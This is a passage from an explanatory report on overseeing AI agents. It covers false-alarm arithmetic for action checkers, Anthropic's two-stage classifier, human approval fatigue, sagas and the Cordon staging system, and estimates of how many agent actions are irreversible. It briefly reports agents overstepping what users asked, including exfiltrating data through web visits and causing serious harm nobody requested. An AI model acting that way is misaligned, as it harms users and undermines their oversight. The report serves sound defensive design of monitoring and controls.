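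Reading also needs more than a permission check when the agent can visit outside websites, because a web address can carry data out of the company. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) examined 29 recorded attacks. A rule that required approval only for writes covered the harmful action in 18 of them. Extending the rule to web visits made after the agent had read data covered all 29.

### Why most alarms can be false

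Suppose 1% of the company's 10,000 actions violate a policy. A checker detects 96% of the violations and wrongly flags 2.5% of the harmless actions. It will raise 96 true alarms and about 248 false ones, and miss 4 violations. The share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}=\frac{0.01\times 0.96}{0.01\times 0.96+0.99\times 0.025}\approx 28\%.$$

Here π is the share of actions that are violations, d is the detection rate, and f is the false-alarm rate. If only 0.1% of actions were violations, the same checker would raise about 10 true alarms and 250 false ones, so only 4% of the alarms would be true.

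Cong and colleagues measured the 96% rate on constructed cases in LatentRiskBench, but the 2.5% rate comes from their audit of a working marketing agent. On the benchmark's harmless cases, the false-alarm rate was 6%, which would mean 594 false alarms instead of 248.

Their checker cost $0.0028 per action and took a median of 430 milliseconds, though 5% of checks took more than 1.9 seconds. Checking all 10,000 actions would cost $28. If a person earning $60 an hour spent five minutes on each of the 344 alarms, the review would take 29 hours and cost $1,720. The total is about $18 per violation found, so the check is worthwhile if finding a violation saves more than that on average. Most of the cost comes from reviewing false alarms, so a cheaper model would hardly reduce it.

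A second check can reduce false alarms. Anthropic's classifier first applies a quick filter that tends to block uncertain cases, then reasons more carefully about whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic measured the false alarm rate on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and the rate of missed violations on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. The table applies the published rates to those 10,000 calls.

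| Checker | Violations found | Violations missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cong and colleagues, with 2.5% false alarms | 96 | 4 | 248 | 28% |
| Cong and colleagues, with 6% false alarms | 96 | 4 | 594 | 14% |
| Anthropic's filter alone | 93 | 7 | 842 | 10% |
| Anthropic's filter and second check | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

In the table, Anthropic's second check produces about 800 fewer false alarms but misses 10 more violations. That is worthwhile when an agent labels tickets but not when it deletes databases. With only 52 cases, the number of missed violations is quite uncertain. The tests involved different kinds of violations, so the table doesn't show whose checker is better.

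How much work a false alarm creates depends on who has to deal with it. In Claude Code, a blocked action goes back to the agent, which usually finds another way, so a false alarm requires one retry. Cursor works similarly. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. An alarm about a finished action creates more work, because somebody has to find out what happened and decide whether to repair it.

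### How much a person can review

Asking a person about every action that might be hard to undo produces a lot of prompts, even though it seems safest. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 770 harmless runs in which an agent had completed its task, and their rule would have required approval at least once in 651 of them (85%).

People stop reading prompts carefully when nearly all of them are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts.

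The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues did much better, but half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Anthropic's testers might have been more careful with their own projects, and the company has an interest in promoting its automatic check, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users may choose different modes for different kinds of work. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. People are more likely to review these actions carefully if they don't also have to approve hundreds of routine commands.

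### Hold, roll back, compensate or report

When a check finds a mismatch between the expected and actual effects, the company can respond in four ways.

| Response | When it is possible | Example | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Before commit | Keep the invoice update in an open transaction while someone looks at the extra notification | A delay |
| Roll back | Someone saved the earlier state and can restore it | Restore the previous version of a file | Loss of other people's later work |
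| Compensate | A second action can offset the first | Refund a duplicate charge | Bank fees, and two extra entries on the customer's statement |
| Report | The company knows whom the action affected | Tell the client that the email went out too early | Whatever the client did after reading it |

Holding the action is the safest response to an alarm that nobody has confirmed. If the company automatically rolled back all 344 flagged actions in the earlier example, it would undo 248 correct ones. The harm from holding an action depends on how urgent it is. A marketing email can usually wait until the afternoon, but a delayed payment might incur a late fee.

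A compensating action can create a new error, so it needs its own expected effects and its own check. For example, a refund is an error if the original charge never went through. Reporting often has to accompany the other responses, because a customer who sees two charges and a refund may still want to know what happened.

### Compensating transactions

The idea of compensation comes from databases. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas for jobs that take too long to run as one transaction, since a transaction that stays open for hours can block other programs. A saga divides the job into short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, and commits each one separately. Each has a compensating transaction, C, that offsets it. If the job fails after step k, the database runs

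$$T_1,\;T_2,\;\ldots,\;T_k,\;C_k,\;\ldots,\;C_2,\;C_1.$$

For example, an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a rental car. It cancels the hotel and then the flight, in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. Unlike a rollback, compensation can't keep others from seeing the bookings before they are canceled, so another traveler may have found the hotel full and gone elsewhere.

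Several agent systems use this idea. *POLAR* (2026) explains that one of them, SagaLLM, prepares compensating actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. Another, STRATUS, has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of the actions taken. Both can help only if a suitable compensation exists. *Revisable by Design* (2026) therefore classes an action as irreversible if it has no compensation or if the compensation's cost is prohibitive. Booking a non-refundable flight for 900 euros would probably count as irreversible, even though the airline has a cancel button.

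### How Cordon holds back a whole task

*Cordon* builds on sagas but tries to avoid the need for compensation by delaying outside effects until the end of a task. It groups all the tool calls for one task into a semantic transaction, which it commits or cancels as a unit.

In the paper's main example, an agent investigates an outage. It reads logs that contain an API key (a secret code that gives programs access to a service), summarizes the errors, writes a note about the repair, and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Each step is reasonable, but the summary could carry the key into Slack. Cordon handles the task in three phases:

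1. **Prepare.** Cordon writes file changes to a separate copy, called shadow state, and puts the Slack message in an outbox without sending it. It also records that the message came from the summary and the summary from the logs.
2. **Validate.** Cordon compares the whole task with the user's request, the agent's authority and the company's policies. The recorded links show that the message derives from a file containing a secret, even if the wording has changed along the way.
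3. **Commit or abort.** If the task passes, Cordon moves the file changes into the real folder and sends the message. Otherwise, it discards the changes and cancels the message.

The condition for a commit is

$$\mathrm{commit}(T)\Rightarrow \mathrm{valid}(T,C_t)\wedge \mathrm{staged}(E)\wedge \mathrm{recoverable}(W,D).$$

T is the transaction, and C_t stands for the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policies at time t. E contains the outside effects, and W and D contain the local writes and deletions. Cordon may commit only if the task is valid, no outside effect has left the outbox, and it can still restore the local files.

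The researchers tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows they built. Without protection, the harmful effect occurred in all 45. Defenses modeled on existing methods stopped 14, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. In one workflow, a cleanup command stayed inside the permitted folder but would have deleted an unusually large number of files. Cordon could count the deletions before any became permanent.

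This is good evidence that holding back a whole task reveals problems that single calls don't. But the researchers chose risks that Cordon was designed to track, so the perfect score doesn't show how well it would perform in a company. When every request was approved, the 45 workflows needed an average of one approval each, and the mean time per task rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. On ordinary tasks from two benchmarks, agents succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it.

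In 15 trials with scripted mistakes, Cordon also rolled back in a median of 4 milliseconds, left no differences in the files, and let the task continue every time. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences, and the task could not continue in any trial. A more thorough Git cleanup succeeded in 12 of the 15 trials but didn't restore changed file permissions in the other 3.

These guarantees end when an effect leaves the outbox. If Cordon crashes after sending the Slack message, it resends the message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. It can't recall a sent message, so it keeps a record for an audit or a compensating action. Holding messages until the end also doesn't suit tasks where the agent needs a reply to continue, such as an answer from a supplier.

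### Testing whether an action is reversible

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No change | Act |
| R1 | The earlier state can return exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action can offset the change at a known, limited cost | Ask, or act within a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
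| R4 | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Never act without authorization |

An action belongs in R1 only if someone saved the complete earlier state, the person or agent responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. PocketOS failed the second condition because it needed its host to recover the data.

The organizer's early email to the client fails the third. Even if she could delete it from the client's inbox, the client would still know about the new time. She can phone to explain and apologize, and this may repair the relationship completely, but it doesn't undo the email. A company that counts such emails as reversible because it can always apologize will check too few of them.

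An undo command is not enough evidence for the other conditions either. In tests on files, databases and browsers, Waghmare and Sufi found several ways in which undoing an action can fail:

- An agent edited a paragraph, and someone then edited another one. Restoring the saved file removed both edits. Merging the versions kept the later edit, but when both edits were on the same line, the merge left the conflict for a person to resolve.
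- An agent created a database table, and someone then added a row to it. Deleting the table also deleted the new row.
- An agent committed changes to Git during an unfinished merge. The documented undo restored the files but lost the record of the merge.
- Closing a browser tab discarded unsaved text. Reopening the tab recovered text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of them recovered it from a rich-text editor.

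These tests are small and deliberately chosen, so they don't show how often recovery fails in practice. They do show why a restoration test should include changes by more than one person. After the table was gone, the database looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so an auditor who compared it only with that starting state would call the restoration perfect, even though someone had lost a row.

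A company can run a better test in a few minutes. It lets the agent move a test meeting, has a colleague add a note to it, and then undoes the move with the permissions that would be available in a real incident. The test passes if the meeting is back at its old time and the note is still there. Even then, the move was not fully reversible if an outside guest got an email in the meantime.

### Estimating how many actions are irreversible

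The best-known estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), for which Claude classified 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents through Anthropic's API. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. Anthropic considers the 73% figure an upper bound.

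Other methods give very different numbers. Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools from 20 servers and classed 115 as irreversible, which is 57% of the 203 tools that do more than read. This is compatible with Anthropic's result because an agent may read and edit files hundreds of times for every email it sends. The labels are also drafts. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 labels with AI help, 75 stayed the same and most of the others moved to a more serious class.

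In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) tracked downloads of publicly available tools. The share of downloads that went to tools for changing things, rather than reading or analyzing them, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads don't show how often agents call a tool, and many of the changes these tools make are easy to reverse. But the trend suggests an estimate from early 2026 may soon be out of date.

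Estimates based on tool calls leave out much of what determines whether an effect is reversible:

- **Hidden effects.** A calendar update looks easy to reverse, but may have sent emails. Anthropic could not see what happened in its customers' systems.
- **Combinations.** Anthropic judged each call separately, so it could not identify harm that several calls cause together.
- **Failed recovery.** Nobody tried to undo the actions, so a missing backup would not affect the classification.
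- **Real and simulated actions.** Some calls came from tests. An email in a test may look irreversible although no customer ever got it.

Hidden effects make the 0.8% figure too low and simulated actions make it too high, and the study doesn't show which error is larger. Long coding tasks also contribute many more calls than short ones, which probably lowers the figure.

A small share of calls can still affect a large share of tasks. If every call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible call. This is only an illustration, because irreversible calls probably cluster in certain tasks. A company could get a better estimate by counting the tasks in its own records that contain an irreversible effect.

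### Spending on prevention or on audits

The case for prevention is strongest when a mistake can't be undone. Some preventive measures also take very little work per action. Replacing a powerful credential with a narrow one takes perhaps an hour and blocks every later attempt to misuse the powerful one. Audits cost money for as long as the agent works. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a poorly tuned monitor can overwhelm the people who use it.

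*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) makes the main opposing argument, that restrictions help only against failures somebody has predicted and monitoring is needed for the rest. For example, nobody can write a rule against a notification sent by a database trigger they don't know about. Tight restrictions also prevent useful work, as Shu's stricter policy did.

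The choice depends on the type of action, as an invented example shows. Suppose each of the company's 100 violations costs $200 if nobody intervenes, and that a check before commit and an audit the next day would each find 96 of them for about $1,750. The check before commit saves the full $200 for each violation it finds. The audit saves 90% of that loss for invoices, because most are easy to correct, but only 10% for emails.

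| Type of action | Saved by a check before commit | Saved by an audit the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Updating invoices | $19,200 | $17,280 |
| Emailing clients | $19,200 | $1,920 |

Auditing invoices saves nearly as much as holding them and doesn't delay any payments, but auditing emails barely covers its cost. The company should therefore spend its money on holding emails and auditing invoices.

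The company can reduce the cost of either method by reserving expensive checks for suspicious actions. Srikumar and Nguyen point to Anthropic's filters for harmful model outputs, where running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what it flagged cut the extra computation from 23% to about 1%. The thorough check can't find violations that the light check misses, so the company should also audit a random sample of the actions that passed. Finding no violations in 300 of these would suggest that fewer than 1% are violations. There could still be nearly 100 missed violations among some 9,700 unflagged actions, so a clean sample of this size is reassuring for ticket labels but not for payments.
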